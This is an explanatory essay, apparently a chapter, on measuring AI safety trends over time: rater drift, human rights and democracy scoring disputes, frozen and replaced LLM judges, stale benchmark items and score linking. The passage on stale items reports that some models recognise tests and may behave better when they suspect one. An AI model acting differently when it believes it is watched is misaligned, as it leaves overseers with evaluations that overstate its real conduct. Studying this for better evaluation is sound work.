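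So we can't assume that raters always grow stricter as an AI assistant improves. A rater who labels short answers one by one, and is never told whether the labels were right, is in much the same position as Levari's students. A rater who searches a long record of an AI agent's actions for one dangerous step is more like a baggage screener, and may start to miss such steps.

Standards also change over decades and across whole professions. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called this "concept creep". He traced abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice through the psychological literature and found that each had expanded to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. For example, the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual described a traumatic event as one outside the range of usual human experience, while the 1994 edition included learning of a relative's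 unexpected death. This evidence shows that definitions have widened, but not why. Levari's experiments lasted a single sitting, so they can't show that rarity caused a change over decades.

### Did human rights improve?

Political scientists have argued for years over a real case of the 20%-and-20% problem. Much of the data on torture, political imprisonment and killings by governments comes from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which researchers convert into scores. On average, the scores barely changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that governments had become less repressive while the monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuse, searching in more places and classifying more acts as abuse.

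He had direct evidence that the reports had changed. The section on torture in the State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. A widely used scale rated torture there as less frequent in 1991 than in 2001, but the extra detail could explain some or all of that difference. Security forces in Guatemala often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, yet Amnesty didn't document the practice until 1976, because its early work concerned political prisoners. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might in future count as torture.

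Fariss then compared two item response models. Both treat a country's respect for human rights in a given year as a hidden quantity, θ, and each possible rating has a cut point, which plays the part of an item's difficulty. Leaving out the middle categories, the chance of the worst rating is:

P(worst rating) = σ(α − βθ)

The cut point is α (alpha), and β (beta) is how strongly the rating depends on θ. A stricter monitor has a higher α. In the older model, α is the same every year, but in Fariss's model, each rating based on the annual reports gets a new α every year.

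If every α could move, the model would have no way to tell better behaviour from laxer standards, or worse behaviour from stricter ones. Fariss therefore kept α constant for a second kind of data, which consists of records of genocides, mass killings and political executions. The people who compile these records go back and correct old entries when new information appears, and extreme events are easier to identify than torture in a cell. An invented country shows how the two kinds of data work together, with β set to 1:

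| | First year | Thirty years later, same standard | Thirty years later, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for rights (θ) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut point for torture ratings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of the worst torture rating | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Cut point for mass killing | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Chance of a recorded mass killing | 12% | 5% | 5% |

The torture ratings in the first and last columns are identical. The fall in mass killings is the only evidence that θ has risen, and hence that the standard for torture must have risen too. With real data, the new model showed a clear improvement in human rights.

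In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) objected that the result depended almost entirely on the rare mass killings. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could influence the scores to a similar degree, the improvement disappeared.

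The experiment with random numbers shows that the annual reports contribute almost nothing to the worldwide average once their cut points can move every year. Anyone who reads the trend as evidence that torture has declined is therefore relying on data about massacres. The reports can still help to rank countries within a year, which random numbers could not do, so the experiment is less damaging than it sounds.

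Fariss replied in 2019 that the changing standard lies in how monitors produce the reports, and that his critics had wrongly looked for it in how academics later turn the reports into scores. He also defended treating mass killing and lesser abuses as parts of one process of repression, and again found improvement using simulations and other ways of modelling time. In the appendix, he wrote that Cingranelli and Filippov had provided little evidence that the standard was not changing.

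Fariss makes the stronger case that monitors became stricter, since the court said so openly and the reports grew tenfold. How much human rights improved is less clear. A government can stop massacring villagers and still torture prisoners as often as before, or torture more of them because it no longer kills them. If that happened widely, the two kinds of abuse don't share one θ, and researchers can't use the drop in killings to adjust the torture scores.

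### Is democracy declining?

In the dispute over democracy, sceptics doubted that a fall in the scores meant democracy itself had declined. Most measures of democracy rely at least partly on experts' judgements. The largest project, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), asks experts on each country about matters such as press freedom and the independence of courts. Its scores and several others show a worldwide decline over the past decade or so.

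In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy. They considered two reasons for the disagreement with expert ratings. Leaders might have turned to subtler ways of undermining democracy that only an expert would recognise, or the experts might have become stricter or more pessimistic, perhaps because of the amount of alarming news about democracy. They argued that the existing evidence did not justify the claim of a major decline, but they didn't claim to have proved the second explanation.

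Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem answered that the countable indicators leave out much of what democracy means and require judgements of their own. They also reported no good evidence that changing bias among experts explained the decline. The omission is serious, because a government can take over the television stations and pack the courts while still holding elections, and it may lose one anyway. But if such tactics usually worked, incumbents should be winning more often, so the election results can't be dismissed.

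Researchers from Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys experts and the public about American democracy, used 19 rounds of its surveys to look for bias. Experts who took part more often, had also worked for V-Dem, or were vocal about democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the others. This is evidence against the idea that a few activists lower the average, but all the experts could still have become stricter together. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly.

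A shared shift is also the hardest kind to detect with V-Dem's statistical model. The model allows thresholds to differ between experts, and uses anchoring vignettes to help estimate them, but ordinarily treats each expert's thresholds as constant over the years. If all the experts grew stricter at the same rate, its estimates would show a decline in democracy. Asking the experts whether their standards have changed would help only a little, because the students in Levari's study changed theirs even while trying to keep them constant.

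### Something has to stay fixed

In both disputes, two explanations fit the same ratings. If governments abuse people less and monitors lower their threshold for calling something abuse by the same amount, the reports stay the same. As with the five-item test in two languages and the dispute over American tolerance, more ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

Researchers therefore have to assume that something stayed the same. Fariss assumed this of the records of mass killings, Little and Meng of the meaning of election results, and V-Dem of each expert's thresholds. Each assumption can reasonably be doubted, and a reader's conclusion about the trend depends largely on which one they accept.

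Evaluators of AI can keep an assistant's full answer from 2024 and show it to new raters in 2026. The answer has not changed, so any change in its rating must come from the raters, their instructions or what they know about the world. Nobody can re-examine a Guatemalan prison as it was in 1981, and rereading the 329 words with today's definition of torture would not recover abuses that the State Department never heard about.

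This deals only with the last of Fariss's three mechanisms, in which monitors classify more acts as abuse. Evaluators can also look harder, for instance by pressing the assistant over ten turns where they once asked a single question, and they can look in more places by adding languages. Either change will uncover more harm in 2026 even if the assistant and the raters have not changed. To measure the trend, evaluators need 2026 outputs produced with the 2024 prompts and the same effort, alongside any newer and harder tests.

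### How to re-rate old outputs

The evaluator begins in the first year by storing a random sample of outputs. The sample must include outputs that raters passed as well as those they flagged, because raters applying a wider standard would flag some of the outputs that originally passed. Each stored output needs its full context, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions to the assistant and any actions the assistant took. The evaluator should also keep the rating guidelines, the training examples given to raters and the vignettes.

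In the later year, the same people rate old and new outputs together. They shouldn't know which is which, since a rater who expects progress may rate newer outputs more generously. Even with dates and model names removed, an older model's style can give it away. To check for this, the evaluator can ask raters at the end to guess the year of some outputs. If they guess well, the evaluator can see whether the outputs they took for old ones got harsher ratings than others of the same age.

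The order in which raters see the outputs also matters. If they score a month of old outputs and then a month of new ones, serious cases may become rarer halfway through, as the targets did for the students Levari and colleagues tested. Each batch should contain the same proportion of old and new outputs, in random order. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the remaining targets covered a wider range, so that the ambiguous cases kept their relative position. This is a reason to include some clearly serious examples in every batch, even after the assistant has stopped producing them. These examples shouldn't count towards either year's result.

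Any feedback raters get should be on the same practice cases in every round, since feedback can reverse the direction of the drift. Ratings of the new outputs should come from the mixed batches too, because a routine round of only new outputs may already have made the raters stricter.

An evaluator also has to tell raters which year's circumstances to assume. An answer that revealed a user's religion in 2024 may have been harmless then but dangerous after a change of government. A rater who marks it as severe in 2026 could be applying the old standard to new facts. Attaching a short note on the conditions at the time of the answer prevents evaluators from mistaking such a rating for a stricter standard.

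### Twenty per cent in both years

Take the assistant from the start of this section. The evaluator stored 2,000 outputs in 2024 and collected another 2,000 in 2026 with the same prompts. Raters in the mixed round call 35% of the old outputs seriously harmful and 20% of the new ones. The evaluator has also kept a judge model from 2024, which had matched that year's raters, and it flags 9% of the new outputs:

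| | By 2024 standards | By 2026 standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 outputs | 20% | 35% |
| 2026 outputs | 9% | 20% |

The two published figures lie on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, and they hide everything of interest. Reading down a column holds the standard fixed and compares the assistant's behaviour. It improved by 11 points under the 2024 standard and by 15 points under the 2026 standard. Reading across a row holds the outputs fixed and compares the standards, which became stricter by 15 points on the old outputs and 11 on the new ones. So the unchanged 20% breaks down in two ways:

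- 0 = 15 points of stricter standards − 15 points of better behaviour (by 2026 standards)
- 0 = 11 points of stricter standards − 11 points of better behaviour (by 2024 standards)

Both results are correct. If everything seriously harmful by the 2024 standard is also seriously harmful by the 2026 standard, which adds some milder cases, then the graver cases fell from 20% to 9% and the milder ones from 15% to 11%. Behaviour improved by 11 points on the old standard and by 15 on the new one, which counts both kinds. In relative terms, the improvement is larger under the old standard, at 55% against 43%, because the developers made more progress on the graver cases. Averaging the two results to 13 points would describe neither and would hide where the progress was.

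With 2,000 outputs in each cell, the margin of error from chance alone is about 2 points for the 11-point improvement and about 3 points for the 15-point improvement. If only 400 outputs from each year were re-rated, the margin for the 15-point improvement would be about 6 points, still small enough to establish that behaviour improved.

The 9% is the least certain figure in the table. The 35% comes from people who applied one standard to both sets of outputs. Nobody can do the same with the human standards of 2024, because after two years even the original raters can't reliably return to the standards they used then. The 9% comes instead from the stored judge, which agreed with those raters on the 2024 outputs but may miss new kinds of harm from the newer assistant. To check this, the evaluator can ask people to apply the old guidelines to a few hundred of the 2026 outputs. If they find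 many grave cases that the judge passed, the real figure is higher than 9% and the improvement by 2024 standards is smaller than 11 points.

### What a frozen judge preserves

A frozen judge model keeps the same weights, instructions and settings, so apart from random variation it gives the same output the same score every year, which human raters can't guarantee. The judge also keeps making the same mistakes, and these distort a trend unless they are about equally common in old and new outputs.

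Keeping a judge unchanged is hard if the model runs on another company's computers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may retire or update models without notice. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a test of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge labelled the same 150 answers differently a day later, although the researchers had changed nothing. A Claude judge repeated 95.3% of its earlier decisions on whether an answer endorsed the biased view. The researchers then used a single version of the Gemini software and rescored the affected answers in one day. A model whose weights the evaluator can download and store avoids the problem, though it may be a weaker judge.

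Keeping the same written criteria is not enough if the judge changes. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of language models trained on old Polish texts, five judge models applied the same criterion to the same 301 passages and labelled between 6.3% and 39.9% of them prejudiced, depending on the judge. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found that when the definition of bias changed, language models followed the new one more literally than people did. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges kept most of their verdicts when given new information about the context. The effect of revising a definition is therefore hard to predict, so an evaluator has to measure it for each judge.

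### What a new judge changes

Replacing the model used as a judge can change the results by more than most real changes in behaviour do. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of commercial models review the same scientific papers. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share that Claude Opus rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. The share fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Telling the Opus judges that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap between them, which was then 79 points.

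The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 submissions, but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. So a correlation between an old judge and a new one is poor evidence that their percentages are comparable. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) points out that agreement rates can mislead in the same way. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs could flag 30% where they flag 20%, if every disagreement is over an output that only the judge flags.

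To find the source of the strictness, Guo also removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate the papers from the critiques alone. Replacing the old version's critiques with the new version's lowered the share of acceptable papers by 35 percentage points, so much of the change lay in what the judge wrote before giving a verdict. In a neutral rewrite that kept only the technical points, the later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the earlier one. Another model checked a sample and found that the papers' text supported 83% of the later version's points and 87% of the earlier one's. The newer judge seems mostly to have looked harder, like Fariss's monitors, though it may also have raised its standard for a given paper.

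Newer judges aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma was stricter on specially constructed examples, but the difference was too small to be sure of on ordinary ones. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults and match each to a remedy:

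| What changed in the new judge | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All scores moved up or down | The order of the items is the same | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| The judge weighs things differently | Items change places by more than random variation explains | Score the old items again |
| The judge no longer tells items apart | Most items get the same score | Don't use it for this task |

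They estimate that about 200 scores on a varied set of known examples are enough to tell which fault is present. Converting the old scores takes little work, but no conversion can restore the order of two items that have changed places. For a trend in serious harm, rescoring the stored outputs is usually worth the effort.

A company that monitors its assistant daily needs to detect changes in the judge sooner than a yearly comparison would allow. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples into the daily stream. Changes in the assistant can't affect the scores of those examples, so if the scores move, the judge has changed. In a test with a real switch of judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, it did so in 110 of 120. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance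 test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. If the assistant and the judge change at about the same time, Li's rule reports only the judge's change, so someone has to rescore the recent outputs to find out whether the assistant changed too.

### Does a judge's standard depend on what else it reads?

Freezing a judge would not be enough if, like Levari's students, it judged each answer against the others around it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small language models numbered lists of sentences and asked them to pick out the harmful ones, which made up between 5% and 50% of each list. They report that detection by one model, Llama 3, improved steadily as that share rose, though they summarise all three models as performing best at 25%. Llama 3 also found a larger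 fraction of the harmful sentences, which, unlike some measures of accuracy, does not rise automatically when harmful sentences are more common.

If current judges behave the same way, their error is the opposite of the one in the dot experiment. As an assistant improves and harmful passages become rarer, the judge would miss a larger share of those that remain and exaggerate the progress. The models in this test had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far behind today's judges, so the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over, but guarding against it takes little work. The evaluator can have the judge score each output separately, which removes the influence of neighbouring outputs. A long output can still mix harmful and harmless text, so the evaluator should also insert known harmful passages into long records and check that the judge finds them as often when they are rare as when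 they are common.

When Llama 3 scored a set of online comments one at a time, it called 37% of them toxic, though people had labelled only 11% that way. When it scored them in lists, the share it flagged was closer to the human figure, but it often flagged the wrong comments. An evaluator who switches from lists to single items between two years will therefore create a jump in the results, and should rescore the older outputs in the new format.

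### When a stricter standard is an improvement

This does not mean that the 2024 standard was right. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper should start to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to treat jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. They take no position on whether the wider concepts of abuse or prejudice are good or bad.

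The European Court raised its standard for torture deliberately, explained why and could have applied the new standard to older cases, none of which is true of a tired rater whose threshold slips over an afternoon. An evaluator can often distinguish a deliberate change from drift by experiment. If raters return to their earlier judgements when the batch again contains plenty of grave cases, the mixture caused the stricter standard and the evaluator should remove it. If the stricter standard persists in any mixture, it may still be a mistake, but the evaluator needs an argument to keep or reject it.

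A good argument for a new standard will usually refer to consequences. Suppose raters in 2024 passed answers in which the assistant agreed with a user's delusions, and later research established that such answers make some users stop taking their medication. Because severity is defined as expected loss, the answers were already harmful in 2024, and the raters underestimated the harm. The evaluator should adopt the new standard and apply it to the old outputs, which will rightly make the 2024 assistant look worse. The evaluator should do the same when a new judge detects real defects that its predecessor missed.

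Opinion can also change while the expected losses stay the same. For example, raters may have come to dislike a blunt tone and begun to call it seriously harmful, although nobody is worse off. This shift in opinion may be a good reason to change how the assistant talks, but it belongs in a separate measure of what users find acceptable.

For decisions about the current assistant, the evaluator should use the best standard available now. For the trend, the evaluator needs to apply the same standard to both years. Where the stored outputs and judge allow it, the evaluator should publish all four cells of the table. A developer who reports only the column with the larger improvement has picked a result, just like one who picks the definition after seeing the scores.

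## Replacing stale items without breaking the trend

Rerunning the 2024 prompts in 2026 can show how an assistant has changed, but only if the prompts still measure the same thing. Some won't, perhaps because a scam they describe has died out or because newer models have trained on them. Keeping those prompts makes the score meaningless, but if the evaluator simply replaces them, nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or from the test.

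### Five ways an item goes stale

The correct answer to a test item can change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 test that still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit.

The specific form a harm takes can die out, or a new one can appear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean ham and is now also a political insult. Older hate speech tests won't cover the insult. One of the five safety test developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mentioned bad advice about the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy as a harm that had recently become common.

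Models can also improve until they all pass an item. It may still be a good sign of harm, but it no longer separates one model from another.

Once an item is public, it can leak into training data. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed considered a prompt valid only until its author shares it with anyone. That is probably too strict, but a model that has trained on a published prompt may refuse that exact request and comply with a reworded one.

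Finally, models can recognise that they are being tested. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found recurring signs of this in four of 16 models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it normally behaves.

| What has changed | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Strong recent models agree with one another but not with the key | Correct the key and rescore stored answers |
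| The concrete form | Local informants don't recognise the act, or users report harms that no item covers | Write new items |
| The models' level | Nearly all models pass | Add harder items and keep a few old ones in case behaviour gets worse |
| The item's secrecy | Models do better on the published wording than on rewordings | Replace the item and keep the new one private |
| Models' ability to spot a test | Models mention testing in their reasoning, or behave differently in a more realistic version | Make the scenario more realistic |

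If an item was wrong from the start, rather than going stale, the evaluator should correct it in every year's results, since no year's scores were right. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU.

### Outdated answers in factuality tests

Jiang and colleagues measured how often the correct answer had changed in five tests of factual knowledge published between 2017 and 2023. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, looked up the current answers on Wikipedia and the wider web, and put the questions to eight models. Their three measures all leave out questions whose answers don't change:

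- dataset drift score: the share of questions for which the test's answer differs from the current one
- evaluation misleading rate: the share for which a model gives the current answer and the test marks it wrong
- temporal alignment gap: the share of a model's answers that match current facts, minus the share that match the test's answers

As of 19 July 2025, the drift score, which is the share of time-sensitive questions with outdated answers, ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. The outdated share of a whole test is much lower. If a fifth of a test's questions are time-sensitive and 37% of those have outdated answers, the answer key is wrong for about 7% of the test.

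Even so, the errors distort comparisons between models. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test. The much smaller Llama 3.2 model was marked wrong for this on 8.7% to 10.6%. Outdated keys therefore lower the scores of well-informed models more than those of poorly informed ones, and make progress look smaller than it is. About 70% of the alignment gaps were positive, meaning the models usually agreed with current facts more often than with the tests.

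The drift scores are probably somewhat too high. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the lookup procedure's answers reflected the evidence it had found, and a wrong lookup can make a correct answer key appear outdated. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. Its questions are yes-or-no, so a key that was wrong 64% of the time would be less accurate than random guessing. If every answer had been a plain yes or no, each model would have matched either the old answer or the current one on every outdated question. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B matched exactly one of the two on only 26% to 41% of those questions. Many answers must have taken some other form, and the comparison may have counted them as disagreements. The range for the other four tests, 24% to 37%, is more plausible.

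### A test that survived a year

Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, reached a more reassuring result with a test of search systems. The test has 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and a system has to find documents that help answer them. Kuissi and colleagues compared the contents of ten code repositories in October 2024 and October 2025, and found that LangChain's own documentation had shrunk by 67%.

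A judge model replaced the old list of relevant documents by marking which candidate documents from 2024 and 2025 supported the key facts in each answer. For 202 of the 203 questions, the 2025 documents still supported every key fact. Much of the information had moved, however. LangChain's main repository supplied 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025.

The ranking of 14 search systems also held up well. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It was 0.978 for finding relevant documents (1 of 91 pairs reversed), 0.846 for a measure that also rewards placing varied, relevant results near the top (7 reversed), and 0.692 for covering all the key facts (14 reversed). The scores were less stable. The average on the second measure fell from 0.408 to 0.386 although the systems hadn't changed, so a new system tested only on the 2025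 documents would have looked slightly worse than it was.

The two studies differ mainly because Jiang and colleagues kept the old answers and selected questions whose answers change, while Kuissi and colleagues refreshed the scoring and used every question after only one year. "Answerable" is also a weaker standard than "correct", because the key facts came from answers that programmers had already given, so a document supporting an obsolete fix would still count. Together, the results suggest that a question often remains usable after its answer key is out of date, and that an evaluator should try updating the key before writing a new question.

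### Few audits of behaviour tests

Such audits are hard to find for tests of honesty or refusals. For hate speech, Di Bonaventura and colleagues say that researchers had studied how changing language affects model training but not how it affects the tests.

In one study, 20 models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. They also classified 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence used an older expression and the other replaced it with a newly coined word or new usage that had the same meaning. Six of the models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, which is direct evidence that new vocabulary can affect the results.

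Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these tasks with their rankings on four established hate speech tests. The correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, whereas the established tests had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another. All eight 90% intervals include zero, so the results don't show that the rankings are opposed, but most intervals rule out close agreement. Age may not explain the weak correlations, because the dated posts come from a different collection than the established tests and may differ from them in topic and region.

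Performance on hateful posts also declined over the years, but a change in the sample may explain much of this. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The scores of another model, which never correctly flagged a hateful post, imply that the share of such posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others would score 0.76 on the 2017 mix and 0.63 on the 2022 mix.

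Developers seldom do this kind of maintenance. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers, and only one regularly updated a published test. That developer estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset. The others had made no updates and planned none, partly because they didn't know whether anyone used their tests. Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't represent the field, but their reasons are plausible.

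### Whether to change the measure at all

Survey researchers have a rule against replacing questions. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005) states it as "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Smith, who worked on the General Social Survey, shows how easily people break the rule by accident. In one international survey, a country lost the last question on a scale when someone copied a page from A4 onto shorter American paper. In Detroit, answers to an open question seemed to shift between 1955 and 1971, but the difference disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers.

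Smith adds a second law, that the measure should change when a constant question no longer gives constant measurement. In the 1930s a pension of $200 a month for each elderly couple was a lavish proposal, but the same words would describe a miserly one today. In 1954 Gallup pollsters asked which American city had the "gayest night life", and they couldn't expect people to understand that question the same way now. But Smith thinks the first law is enough in the vast majority of cases. Of ten basic background questions in the General Social Survey, six stayed the same from 1972 to 2004.

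Stouffer's questions about communists were kept the same so that answers could be compared over time, but they measured tolerance less and less well as fewer people opposed communists. Asking people about the group they like least measures tolerance again, but the answers can't be compared directly with those from 1954.

Asking both questions in one later year wouldn't have repaired the break, because a conversion works only if the relation between the old and new measures stays the same. In the earlier illustration, the communist question gave 32% in 1954 and 46% in 2005. Opponents' tolerance stayed at 25%, so the least-liked question would give 25% both times. A researcher who asked both questions in 2005 would find a gap of 21 points, subtract it from the 1954 figure and conclude that only 11% had been tolerant then, but the true gap in 1954 was 7 points.

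The old question still provides the only direct evidence from the 1950s, but the new one provides better evidence about tolerance, so neither law fully settles this case. Gibson was sensible to ask both in 2005, because this continued the old series without relying on it alone.

An AI evaluator who has stored a 2024 model can give it a new item in 2026, whereas a survey researcher can't put a new question to the American public of 1954. This makes the second law much safer to follow for evaluators who keep their old models.

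### How to replace items

The evaluator should schedule audits, perhaps every six months, and hold an extra one after an event such as a change in the law. At each audit, local informants check the keys and the concrete forms, and the evaluator compares models' results on published prompts with their results on reworded versions.

Evaluators should retire items by a written rule. San Joaquin and colleagues list reasons for retiring a test, including saturation, leaks, obsolete tasks and changes in meaning, but they set no thresholds, so each evaluator has to choose some. For example, an evaluator might retire an item if two of three informants say that the act no longer happens, or if models pass the published wording at least 10 percentage points more often than its rewordings. An item's effect on the assistant's score must never be a reason to retire it. Because companies have little incentive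 to give up tests that make them look good, San Joaquin and colleagues would let outside bodies, such as government agencies, retire a test whose developers won't or can't.

Authors then write the new items from the unchanged definition. They might replace a prompt about forging a cheque with one about cloning a relative's voice, because both lead to the same loss. As with local items, they shouldn't select new items by trying prompts on a current model.

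The new version should keep a good share of the old items, and the evaluator should run both versions in full on the same models. Smith likewise advises survey researchers never to simply replace an old measure with a new one. The General Social Survey, for instance, coded people's occupations under both an old and a new system from 1988 to 1990.

American schools provide a larger precedent. Many questions in a long-running national test of reading and mathematics dated from the late 1960s, according to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*, a report from the US National Center for Education Statistics. In 2004 the centre replaced reading passages on outdated issues, among other changes. As NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* explains, it randomly assigned students to the original or the revised test, so that the groups would be equally able. About 14,000 students took the original reading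 test and 24,100 the revised one, by the count in The Nation's Report Card's *Who Took the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment?*

The revised test also offered accommodations to students with disabilities and students still learning English, many of whom the original test would have excluded. Results differed between the two versions, with nine-year-olds, for example, scoring lower on the revised one. NCES attributed the differences entirely to the additional students and concluded that the trend could continue. The test's governing board, NAGB, nevertheless describes the trend lines as "disrupted in 2004". Changing the items and the population together made the break harder to interpret, so an AI evaluator should avoid adding a new language or user group in the same round as new items. Evaluators don't need to randomly assign AI models to a version, since each model can take both.

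San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a new version number and a report that explains how to read past results. The version number should appear wherever anyone quotes a score.

### Putting new scores on the old scale

Running both versions gives the evaluator the data to link them. Suppose a safety test has 100 items, 25 of which appear in both the old and new versions. The evaluator fits an item response model to each version separately and sets zero at the average difficulty of that version's items.

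On the old scale, the shared items have an average difficulty of −0.2 logits, slightly easier than the old test as a whole. On the new scale their average is +0.3, harder than the new test as a whole. If the shared items still work as they did, the new items must be easier than the ones they replaced. The conversion is:

score on the old scale = score on the new scale + (shared items' average on the old scale − their average on the new scale)

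This year's assistant scores 1.4 on the new scale. On the old scale it stands at 1.4 + (−0.2 − 0.3) = 0.9, slightly below last year's 1.0. Without linking, its chance of handling an item of average difficulty safely would appear to have risen from 73% to 80%. On the old scale the figure is 71%. (If the new version also separates models more or less sharply than the old one, the evaluator has to rescale the scores as well as shift them.)

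The result depends on the 25 shared items, which are the anchors. If three of them have leaked and become 1.5 logits easier for the newer models, the converted score will be 3 × 1.5 / 25 = 0.18 too high, which is more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.0. A DIF check between the years can find a few bad anchors, but not a leak that affects all 25 equally.

The evaluator can run last year's models, whose training ended before the old items leaked, on the new items and use their results to place those items on the old scale. The method fails if the older models pass or fail nearly all the new items, since the evaluator would then learn little about how difficult the items are.

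### How small errors accumulate

Even sound anchors leave some error. If the shared items' individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average shift across 25 items has a standard error of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1, or a margin of about 0.2. With this link, this year's assistant therefore scores somewhere between 0.7 and 1.1. That rules out the apparent rise to 1.4, but the assistant may still have become slightly better or worse.

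Statistical offices use a similar method for prices. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, and the office has to update the basket when people stop renting videos and start paying for streaming. It can price both baskets in the same month and then chain the changes. Suppose the old basket rises from 100 to 103 by the month of the switch. The new basket costs 250 in that month and 255 a year later, a rise of 2%. The index becomes 103 × 255 / 250 = 105.1. The jump from 103 to 250 doesn't affect the index, just as the easier new items shouldn't raise the assistant's score. Price changes are combined by multiplying, whereas changes in logits are added because a logit is a logarithm.

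Chaining also carries every error forward. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and attributed more than half of that to the treatment of new products and changes in quality. Over ten years, an error of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 12%.

For the AI test, independent random errors of 0.1 per link grow to 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 after ten links, giving a margin of about 0.6. A steady bias grows faster. If each link makes the assistant look 0.03 better than it is, the error is 0.3 after ten yearly links and 1.2 after 40 quarterly ones. An evaluator should therefore avoid linking more often than the items require. Every few years, the evaluator can also run the current version on the first year's models to measure directly how far the chain has drifted.

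### Linking whole tests

Linking is already used in measuring capabilities. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 tests, according to its *Overview*. The index is meant to compare models over periods long enough for any single test to become too easy. It keeps old tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande alongside much harder recent ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the two-parameter item response model, with a whole test in place of an item. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An early model and a recent one may have no test in common, but results from a chain of other models that took overlapping sets of tests can still place both on the same scale.

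The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A single number can't show that one model is better at coding and another at understanding images. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models do well on them yet. The method uses each test's average score, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight. Each test also has a single difficulty for all years, so if later models have trained on leaked questions, the index will count their higher scores as greater capability.

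An index of harmlessness could use the same method, but only where different tests rank models similarly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that tests of fraud did this, but tests of privacy largely did not. A combined privacy score would therefore be hard to interpret, however well the evaluator linked the tests.

### Scenarios generated from a description

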